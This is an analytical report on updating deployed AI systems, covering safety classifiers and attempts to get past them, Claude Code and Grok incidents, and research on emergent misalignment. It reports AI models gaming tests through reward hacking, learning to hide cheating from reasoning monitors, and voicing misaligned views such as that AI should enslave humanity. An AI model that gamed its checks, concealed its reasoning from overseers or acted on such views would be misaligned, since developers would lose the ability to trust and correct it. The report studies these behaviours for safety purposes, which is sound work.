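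Some safety changes may not require this trade-off. In 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", part of an effort to help ChatGPT recognise risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without them. That is encouraging for most people, but a strong reaction from the 0.15% who are most attached would barely change an average over everyday chats.

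## Changes made around the model: safety filters, Claude Code and Grok

Users lost a whole model when OpenAI retired GPT-4o, but a developer can also leave a model's weights alone and change something around them, such as a safety classifier, a system prompt or the software that runs the model. These changes resemble browser fixes more closely, because the developer can replace one part and restore the old one if the new one causes trouble. Safety classifiers are the closest match. System prompts and settings are just as easy to replace, but in 2025 and 2026 both Anthropic and xAI found it hard to predict what a small edit would do.

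### A filter that can be replaced separately

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its classifiers. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language that lists what the classifier should block and allow. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow a model to explain high-school chemistry but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes sample requests and answers for each category, and software produces more samples by translating and rewording them. Anthropic uses these samples to train a smaller model to tell permitted from forbidden content. If a new danger appears, staff can add a rule, generate new samples and train a new classifier without changing the model that answers users.

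The classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be to trigger a block. A classifier can miss something harmful or block something harmless, and the developer can count both mistakes. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a test collection while keeping false alarms under fixed limits. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the rate of wrongful refusals in a set of longer conversations by at most half a percentage point. OpenAI had no standard this definite for GPT-4o's personality.

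Anthropic made an early prototype of its safety classifiers very strict, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, which targeted chemical weapons requests, blocked 95% of the attacks in an automated test, whereas the model without classifiers refused 14%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, this version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals, with a larger effect on chemistry questions. The classifiers also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

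*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that uses less computation. As the model writes an answer, it produces internal numbers. A *probe*, a simple calculation on those numbers, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier that reads both sides of the conversation. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the classifier. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches the second stage, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at roughly 1%.

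Anthropic tested the new system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a "shadow deployment", where the system's decisions didn't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of requests, some of which may have been real attempts at misuse. Shadow deployment works well here because a classifier labels a message the same way whether or not anyone acts on the label. It works less well for testing a new personality, because what a person writes next depends on the answer they have just read.

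Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. In the 2026 paper, however, Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of 0.073% for a system of the older design, which makes the drop only about a third.

The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Outside testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to get past the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At the older rate, they would have been expected to find between three and four. If the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no better. Anthropic also tested an intermediate version. Participants in its bounty programme found no method that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

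The design that uses less computing power is also less separate from the model. Its probe uses the internal numbers of one particular model, so retraining that model would probably mean retraining the probe. The connection between filter and model can also fail. During the 2025 tests, one apparent success against the classifiers was caused by a fault in the software that cuts off an answer. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful content, but testers received up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) before the answer stopped.

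### Filters that start too broad, and one that users couldn't see

The narrower biology classifier for Fable 5, released in August 2026, went through the same process. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Anthropic gave no figure for that check, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter misses more dangerous requests than before.

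Anthropic had made the original filter too broad on purpose, because waiting for a precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Starting with a broad filter makes sense when the danger is severe. People with harmless questions get weaker answers until the developer loosens the filter, but no update can take back help that a loose filter has already let through. After the August change, Fable 5 still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5.

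Another of Fable 5's safeguards was at first invisible to users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it weakened the model's answers to some requests about advanced AI development. Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers protested within hours of the launch on 9 June because they could no longer tell a deliberately poor answer from the model's best attempt, a serious problem for anyone about to build on it. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

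Fable 5's users can also turn off automatic switching, according to Anthropic's help pages. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it or choose a less capable model. They can't turn off the filter itself, and a false alarm can cost them money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for biology requests that it blocked before the model produced any output. It billed two other categories the same way, and said false alarms were rarest in these three.

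### What went wrong with Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that uses Claude to read a project's files, run commands and edit code. In March and April 2026, users complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

| Change | Dates live in 2026 | Purpose | Unwanted effect |
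|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
| Old reasoning deleted when a user returned to an idle session | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper restarts | A bug kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | Worse code |

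Anthropic's tests showed that lowering the reasoning effort made results slightly worse, but they didn't measure how much users would mind. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes took so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Medium effort made the waits much shorter, and Anthropic judged this worth the loss of quality. It explained the change in a message inside the program, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, but enough users complained that the company restored high effort after 34 days.

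The deletion bug was an ordinary programming mistake. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that later steps can draw on the reasons for each edit. Anthropic meant the program to delete the old reasoning once when a user returned after a long break, such as two hours, to make restarting quicker and cheaper. Instead, the program deleted all but the most recent block of reasoning with every later request. Claude kept editing with less and less record of what it had been trying to do, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug also stopped the program from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits early.

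The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, a condition that is easy to leave out of a test. CrowdStrike's tests had a similar gap, since none of them used the field that later failed. Two unrelated experiments at Anthropic also made the bug hard to reproduce. One was a display change that suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When it later asked its models to review the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant files, but Opus 4.6 did not.

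Two sentences in the system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a test) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added these limits because Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy. It tested them for several weeks and found no loss of quality.

After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, a method called *ablation*. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limits immediately. It published no margin of error, and one low score among many tests can be chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic had already noted that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the limits may have cut out some useful reasoning.

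### Why the causes were hard to separate

Users could have seen these changes as one long decline. The lower effort and the deletion bug overlapped from 26 March to 7 April. Anthropic added the length limits six days after it fixed the bug, on the same day as a new model. The changes also affected different users. Someone who often returned to idle sessions might have noticed little improvement when Anthropic restored high effort, because the bug was still deleting the model's reasoning.

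Anthropic had started investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its staff nor its tests could reproduce the problems. An outside tester using Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, because none of the changes applied there.

Each change was easy to reverse once Anthropic knew what to reverse. Most of the delay came from working out that something was wrong, finding the cause or deciding that the tradeoff was bad. Anthropic also reset usage limits for all subscribers, which made up for some of the lost use.

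The company promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, separately for each model, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff would use the exact public version rather than a version for testing new features. Any change that might make the model less capable would get a longer trial and a gradual rollout. CrowdStrike had adopted much the same precautions for its content updates.

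An update can make a model's answers worse without changing any instruction or setting. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice about an update to its inference stack, the software that runs the model's calculations. The update lowered the quality of some of Opus 4.1's answers for 56.5 hours between 25 and 28 August 2025. Anthropic restored the old version and began doing the same for Opus 4, which had the same problem. Willison thought the incident notable because complaints that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded. A developer that receives many such complaints can easily dismiss the valid ones.

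### Grok's system prompt

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It replies publicly to posts on the social network X, where many people can see a mistake at once.

In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee for an unapproved change to the system prompt. In a deleted post that Willison quotes, Babuschkin said the employee made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".

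A similar incident followed on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 am Pacific time so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects, such as business software. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change violated company policy and bypassed the existing review process. The company didn't name the person responsible or say how long the change was live.

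xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, an update that xAI did not describe as unauthorised caused a worse failure. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that, at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, it changed code that supplies instructions to Grok and accidentally included old instructions that were no longer meant to be in use. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it had noticed the replies the next morning, so Grok must have kept running for at least three hours afterwards.

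Like Anthropic with Claude Code, xAI used ablation to find the lines responsible. It blamed instructions telling Grok not to fear offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human. Asking a chatbot to match someone's tone is fairly ordinary, but the effect depends on what people write, and some people on X write hateful posts.

### What publishing the prompts revealed

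On 10 July, before xAI had explained the failure, Willison read the published prompt and guessed that a passage about politically incorrect claims was the cause. xAI later blamed different lines, which had never appeared in the published collection. Staff updated that collection by hand, and Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it went live. Chromium's public code is useful to outsiders because Google builds Chrome from it, whereas xAI's collection was a copy that could differ from the prompt Grok was using.

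Even a complete prompt would have given outsiders only part of the information they needed. In a comment that Willison quotes, Ian Bicking doubted that the prompt was the whole explanation, because a small edit doesn't push other companies' models into Nazism. Musk also partly blamed the model. In a 12 July post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage" in the underlying model. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025).

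A prompt change can have unpredictable effects even when the model's weights stay fixed. The same line may be harmless with one model and harmful with another, so Anthropic has good reason to test prompt changes on each model separately.

By 15 July, xAI was editing prompts again for its new model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI added instructions to rely on independent analysis and to distrust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later extended one of them. xAI had already removed the earlier faulty instructions, but jokes about them were still on the web, where a newer model could find them.

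xAI's collection of system prompts was still public in November 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that it covered Grok 4, the bot on X and the instructions that xAI adds to requests through its API. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no system prompts for their leading models. But publishing prompts doesn't prevent bad answers. In March 2026, X was again investigating racist posts by Grok, according to the OECD's *X Investigates Grok Chatbot for Generating Racist and Offensive Posts* (2026). The OECD entry describes the posts as responses to users' prompts and doesn't link them to an update.

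### Who may send an update

Better tests would not have prevented the May incident, because the person who changed Grok's prompt bypassed the review. A system prompt is especially easy to misuse this way because editing it takes only a few words and some access rights, whereas other staff are likely to notice someone retraining a model.

Prompt changes take effect too quickly for a written policy to be a strong enough safeguard. The software that delivers a prompt should block any change that a second person hasn't approved, and should record who made it. An emergency rule could let one person restore the last approved version, since returning to a known prompt is usually less risky than introducing a new one. Two reviewers could still approve a bad change, so testing would still be necessary.

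Some customers worry about the developer as well as its employees. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the company's refusal to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that the government worried Claude might contain restrictions it didn't know about. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company couldn't alter its tools without the military's permission. In an earlier filing, covered in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model and that the Pentagon could test models before deployment.

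If that is right, the customer controls the update channel, much as CrowdStrike's customers now decide when to accept new rules. This control addresses the fear of a sudden remote change, but the customer still doesn't know how the next model will behave. Judge Gregory Katsas raised this problem at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he set aside the kill switch, pointed out that the model was still unpredictable, and said that AI three months later would be "totally different". The appeals court upheld the designation in September, although a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic.

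Giving the customer control can also delay safety fixes. If Anthropic found a dangerous fault in a model the military was already using, it could offer a fix but would have to wait for permission to install it.

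## What else changes when a model is retrained: the experiments

A developer can replace a system prompt or a safety classifier without changing the model, but some faults are in the weights, as GPT-4o's flattery was. To correct such a fault and keep the model's newer abilities, the developer has to train the model further, which can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### Why training is hard to confine

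The fix for a use-after-free bug changes a few lines of code. A programmer can search the browser's code for everything else that uses those lines, and the rest of the program runs as before. The fix can still go wrong, but the programmer has a limited number of places to check.

A language model computes all its answers from largely the same weights, and has no separate lines of code for flattery or explosives. During training, software compares the model's output with the output the developer wants and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would bring the two closer. This calculation doesn't account for what else the weight does. The software then adjusts all the weights accordingly and repeats the process over thousands of examples.

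Suppose a toy model refuses a request when its score reaches 1. The score is the sum of up to three weights: 0.2 if the request asks for instructions, 0.6 if it mentions a bomb and 0.7 if it contains the word "kill". "How do I build a bomb?" scores 0.8, so the model answers. The developer then trains it to refuse that question, which raises the weights for instructions and bombs by 0.2 each. The question now scores 1.2, and the model refuses it. But the higher weight for instructions also raises the score of "How do I kill a frozen program?" from 0.9 to 1.1. The model now refuses that too, although the word "kill" never appeared in the training data.

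The developer could add the frozen program to the training examples, with a normal answer, and training would then produce different weights. This works for any side effect that somebody thinks of beforehand. A real model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled with what it does.

Training fewer weights doesn't solve the problem either. A popular method called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, but the model uses the added weights for every answer.

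*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed AI systems, recommends changing the weights as rarely as possible. New facts and user preferences can go into a memory outside the model, where someone can correct or delete a single item. The framework recommends changing the weights only for patterns that have proved stable, and running regression tests each time. This is good advice for facts, but no one can remove a tendency to flatter by deleting a single item from memory.

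### Counting the answers that change

Abbas and colleagues also propose a simple measure of how much an update has changed a system:

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request of the kind the system receives, and g_t(x) is the outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. g_{t+1}(x) is the outcome from the next version, and D is the probability that the two outcomes differ. A developer can estimate D by running both versions on a fixed set of requests.

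The same formula works if g records whether an answer is right. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on 1,000 medical questions, with these invented results.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 730 | 70 |
| Old version wrong | 110 | 90 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, but the model now gets 70 questions wrong that it used to get right. In total, 180 questions have a different outcome, so D is 18%. The change in accuracy is the gains minus the losses, while D is the gains plus the losses. The losses are therefore half the difference between D and the change in accuracy, or (18 − 4) / 2 = 7% of the questions.

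A high D isn't a fault in itself. OpenAI retrained GPT-5 in October 2025 so that it would answer people in distress differently. Ideally, D would be high for those conversations and low for everything else, but a single figure for all traffic can't show whether it is. If 1 message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, changing the outcome for all of them raises D by only 0.01 percentage points.

Abbas and colleagues also point out that if g records only the type of outcome, D doesn't change when a model that used to give safe advice about a medicine starts giving dangerous advice, because both responses count as "answered". They would use D alongside a test of whether the answers are correct.

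Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Kaplan cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou of how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed between March and June 2023. When they asked the same version the same questions again, they found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A measured D of 5% may therefore come from this randomness alone.

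### Insecure code and what came with it

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on coding tasks in which the assistant always wrote code with security holes that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When they asked the retrained model about other subjects, it praised Nazis, lied about facts, gave dangerous medical advice and asserted that AI should enslave humanity. Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced many other kinds, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*.

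*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control groups from that experiment. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it for a legitimate purpose such as a class on security, also showed no misalignment on the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request made the difference because it gave a reason for the insecure code other than a malicious assistant. If so, someone who checks an update's training data by reading only the answers could approve a harmful set, since the answers were identical in both sets of insecure code.

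A developer that found such a fault would probably try to train it away. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Afterwards the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to fill in a template and format its answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%. That is still only about ten bad answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), so most of the repair had worked.

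The results are more worrying when the bad examples are part of a larger mixture, which is how they would probably get into a real model's training data. After training on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but gave one 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, a situation few developers would think to include in a safety test.

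One of these experiments also bears on Grok. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious assistant. This technique, *inoculation prompting*, makes the bad behaviour less likely to spread by presenting it as something the prompt asked for. When they then tested the model with a prompt very similar to the lines that xAI blamed for the "MechaHitler" posts, it gave especially many misaligned answers. The same prompt did not have this effect on GPT-4.1 without the extra training, or after training on secure code. Nobody has shown that Grok had comparable training, but the experiment makes it more plausible that the prompt was only part of the cause.

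### Cheating in training

Emergent misalignment can also start when a model learns to cheat. In *reward hacking*, a model gets a high score in training without doing the task properly, for instance by making a program pass its tests although the program doesn't work. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied this in coding environments that the company used for real training. Their model had first learned about such cheats from specially written documents.

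According to Kaplan, the model that learned to cheat became misaligned on six evaluations, including tests for sabotage and for pretending to have good values. MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave it more safety training with chat-style prompts. It behaved well in chat tests again but still misbehaved when it acted as an agent, carrying out steps instead of only talking. Anyone who checked the repair only with chat questions would have thought it was complete.

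*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models and training tools, found less misalignment than the original experiment. The models consistently learned to cheat, and in some of them this evidently led to severe misalignment on some tests, but the rates were neither high nor consistent across all the tests.

Some runs in the replication also used a common safeguard, a penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from its earlier output. These models showed less of the wider misalignment, but they still learned to cheat, and their written reasoning now described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

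Google found something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. During this small run, which wasn't part of any production model, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. The share of cheats the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

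If the number of cheats rose in line with those signs, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. Someone monitoring only the words would have concluded that the problem was shrinking quickly.

In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model not to mention cheating. It doesn't show that the penalty increased cheating, which might have risen anyway. Kaplan says that Baker and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2025, when they penalised a model each time a monitor caught it misbehaving and the model learned to write innocent-looking reasoning.

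An accident like this is especially dangerous with automatic updates. Developers read a model's reasoning to check whether an update has gone wrong, and here the training made that check less reliable while the visible results improved.

### Drift at known doses

Kaplan's own study, from October 2026, treats a behavioural test as a measuring instrument that needs calibrating before use. It uses two small open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which can't.

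Kaplan produced drift of a known strength by training copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same, so only the share of harmful answers differed. Kaplan compared each copy with the one trained entirely on correct advice to separate the effect of the harmful advice from that of further training in general.

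The main tests used three sets of prompts, none of them about medicine. The first set had 30 questions, each in six wordings, that tested whether the model would turn down resources or powers its task didn't require. The second had 30 questions that tested whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and the third had 35 harmful requests. Another AI model classified each reply as aligned or misaligned.

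Kaplan first ran a *null test*, in which every version of the model answered every question twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the self-interest questions, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference looked statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, as expected with a 5% error rate. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The AI grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored the same replies, so asking more questions would improve precision much more than finding a better grader.

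The table gives the change in aligned answers to the self-interest questions, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | – |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | – |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

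With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected by the training until 90% of the training answers were harmful, but with reasoning off, the same weights showed a clear change at 50%. Answers to new medical questions followed the same pattern. The copy trained on 75% harmful advice gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% of the time with it off.

Very little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, the drop was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points when Qwen reasoned for at most 256 tokens, which usually wasn't enough for it to finish. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to hide some of the change, but that result is less certain.

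Kaplan found little sign that Qwen's aligned answers concealed misaligned reasoning. Misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer made up less than 2% of its replies. In MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, this combination made up 40% to 80% of the misaligned responses.

One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how Qwen answers when it doesn't reason. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence. Reasoning also brought every version close to a perfect score, which leaves less room for differences but can't account for a gap of 30 points.

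These results matter for updates because a company can change how much a model reasons without changing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic both reduced reasoning in some of their products in early 2026. Kaplan's experiment shows that a safety test result at one reasoning setting may not hold at another, and Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off. The experiment used small models and deliberately bad data, so it doesn't show that either company's change exposed a problem.

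An overall score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, the fully harmful training lowered Qwen's combined score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered its self-interest score by about 18. Kaplan chose to study self-interest after seeing that large drop, so the main study used new questions and found a smaller drop of 12 points.

Developers can also look for drift inside the model. Kaplan checked Qwen's internal numbers for signs of power-seeking. At the 75% dose, this reading had moved 71% of the way to its value in the fully harmful copy. But training on correct advice alone had shifted the reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content, without making the answers more self-interested. Developers can use the reading to detect that training has changed a model, but they need a comparison with harmless training to tell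 whether the change is bad.

### From 0.4% to 0.9%

Suppose a developer measures a model's rate of misaligned answers as 0.4% before an update and 0.9% after it. Kaplan uses this example to ask how many answers it takes to tell such a change from noise. The standard formula for the number of independent answers from each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.009, the term in square brackets is about 0.0129 and the squared difference is 0.000025. The test therefore needs about 4,050 answers per version, or 8,100 altogether.

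A smaller test is easy to misread. With 1,000 answers per version, the developer would expect four bad answers before the update and nine after. Even if both versions gave bad answers at the same rate, 13 bad answers would split at least that unevenly about a quarter of the time.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but answers to rewordings of one question tend to agree. In Kaplan's data, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which would raise the requirement to about 12,000 answers per version. Kaplan adds that a test with eight questions, like Betley and colleagues', has only eight independent units however many answers it collects. That is right for estimating a rate for conversations in general, but many answers to each question are enough to find out whether an update changed the model's answers to those eight questions.

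OpenAI's deployment simulation uses enough conversations to easily detect a rise from 0.4% to 0.9%. But detecting a rare harm that doubles from 1 in 100,000 answers to 2 in 100,000 would take about 2.4 million answers per version, and each would need an accurate grade.

### Evidence that retraining can stay narrow

Betley, Dubiński and Kaplan set out to cause drift by training models on bad examples. A company that retrains a model for safety uses examples of good behaviour, so the control groups in these experiments may be a better guide to what a safety update does.

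The results from those groups are mostly reassuring. Dubiński and colleagues trained seven copies of GPT-4.1 on secure code and found almost no misaligned answers, with or without cues from the training. In Kaplan's study, training on correct medical advice barely changed Qwen's self-interest score, which went from 95.6% to 96.6%, and training on prudent financial advice had no measurable effect on either model.

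Even training on bad examples doesn't always make a model behave badly on other tasks. Kaplan cites work by Dickson (2025), who trained nine open models on insecure code and found misaligned answers only 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07%. Betley and colleagues had found that Qwen 2.5 models were relatively unaffected by insecure code. Nghiem and colleagues later made one of these models misaligned by training it on bad medical advice, so resistance to insecure code doesn't make a model safe in general.

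The best example from a real product is probably OpenAI's update to how GPT-5 responds to users in distress. The update greatly improved those responses and had few visible side effects, though OpenAI could report only on what it had tested.

Training a model on good examples can still do some damage. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, and with only 35 requests they are imprecise, but Qi and colleagues had already found in 2024 that harmless training data can weaken refusals. Nghiem and colleagues found that long training on ordinary instructions weakened resistance to sycophancy. Training on correct advice also made Qwen reason at much greater length. On 30% of the questions, it used up its 8,000-token limit without answering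 at least once, which the original model almost never did.

A safety update is therefore unlikely to make a chatbot praise Nazis. It is more likely to weaken something the model learned in earlier training, as when OpenAI's new reward signals weakened the one that had limited GPT-4o's flattery. Reward hacking is the main exception, because a model can learn to cheat in ordinary training without anyone giving it bad examples.

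Changing the prompt seems less risky in this respect. Kaplan placed 100 exchanges with harmful medical advice before each question, written as if Qwen had given the advice. With reasoning on, Qwen's self-interest score stayed within 2.5 points of its score when the exchanges contained correct advice, and it gave no harmful medical answers. However, it failed to finish 55 of 790 answers. A developer could have removed the exchanges and had exactly the same model as before.

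For changes to the weights, Kaplan recommends training the model twice, with and without the part of the data in question, and comparing the results. Each copy should answer the questions twice, to show how much its answers vary when the weights stay the same. Comparing the two copies separates the effect of the new material from the effect of training in general, but it requires a second training run. A browser engineer can make the same comparison by compiling the program again without the fix.

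## Gemini Nano in Chrome, and models no vendor can update

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on their developers' servers, so a retrained model takes up no space on users' computers. Google's Gemini Nano is a small language model that runs on the user's machine. Chrome downloads it automatically and replaces it with newer versions.

### A four-gigabyte component

Chrome delivers Gemini Nano as a component, a part that updates separately from the browser. Most components are tiny. The list of known-bad certificates in Microsoft's Edge, which has the same kind of updater, took up 22 kilobytes in 2020, according to text/plain. Gemini Nano takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly 180,000 times as much. The updater does suit an optional model in one respect, because Chrome must be able to run when a component is missing.

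Chrome usually starts downloading Gemini Nano when a website or browser extension first requests it, according to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025). Chrome runs a short graphics test to estimate the computer's speed, then picks a version with about 4 billion weights or one with about 2 billion. Some computers without a fast enough graphics chip run the model on the main processor, and others don't get it at all. The requirements in Google's *The Prompt API* (2025) include 22 GB of free disk space and an unmetered connection.

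When Google releases a new version of Gemini Nano, Chrome downloads it in the background while the old one keeps working, then uses the new one for the next request without a restart. This is smoother than updating Chrome's own code, which stays vulnerable until the user restarts the browser. But each update requires downloading the whole model again, because the weights can differ so much between versions.

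### The download that nobody asked for

On 24 April 2026, Chrome installed Gemini Nano on computer scientist Alexander Hanff's Mac while nobody was using the browser. Hanff had created a new Chrome profile the day before for an automated privacy audit of 100 websites. The audit software opened each page, waited five minutes and moved on, without typing or clicking. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, published on 4 May, Hanff reconstructed the installation from macOS's log of file changes. Chrome created a folder for the model at 16:38 and moved the finished file into it about 14 minutes later. In the same few minutes, it unpacked an update to its list of revoked certificates.

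The usual trigger doesn't explain this download, since Google instructs websites in its documentation to wait for a user action before starting the model. But according to the same documentation, if a profile is new and scam detection is active, a website can trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available. One of the audited sites may have done that. Chrome may also have started the download without any request, since Hanff found the `OnDeviceModelBackgroundDownload` feature switched on.

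Hanff also cited reports from Windows users that Chrome downloaded the file again after they deleted it. A reporter confirmed this on a Mac, where the file came back within minutes, according to Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*. The reporter found no such file on a second Mac or on a coworker's laptop. Google says that when Chrome deletes the model to free up disk space, it waits for a new request before downloading it again, but Chrome evidently didn't wait after the reporter deleted the file.

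Hanff's main legal argument rests on Article 5(3) of the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before anyone stores information on a user's device, unless the storage is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. Chrome works without Gemini Nano, and Hanff had not requested anything that needed it. He also argued that Google had breached the transparency rules of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. Malwarebytes' *Google Chrome’s silent 4GB AI download problem* (2026) pointed out that no court had tested these claims.

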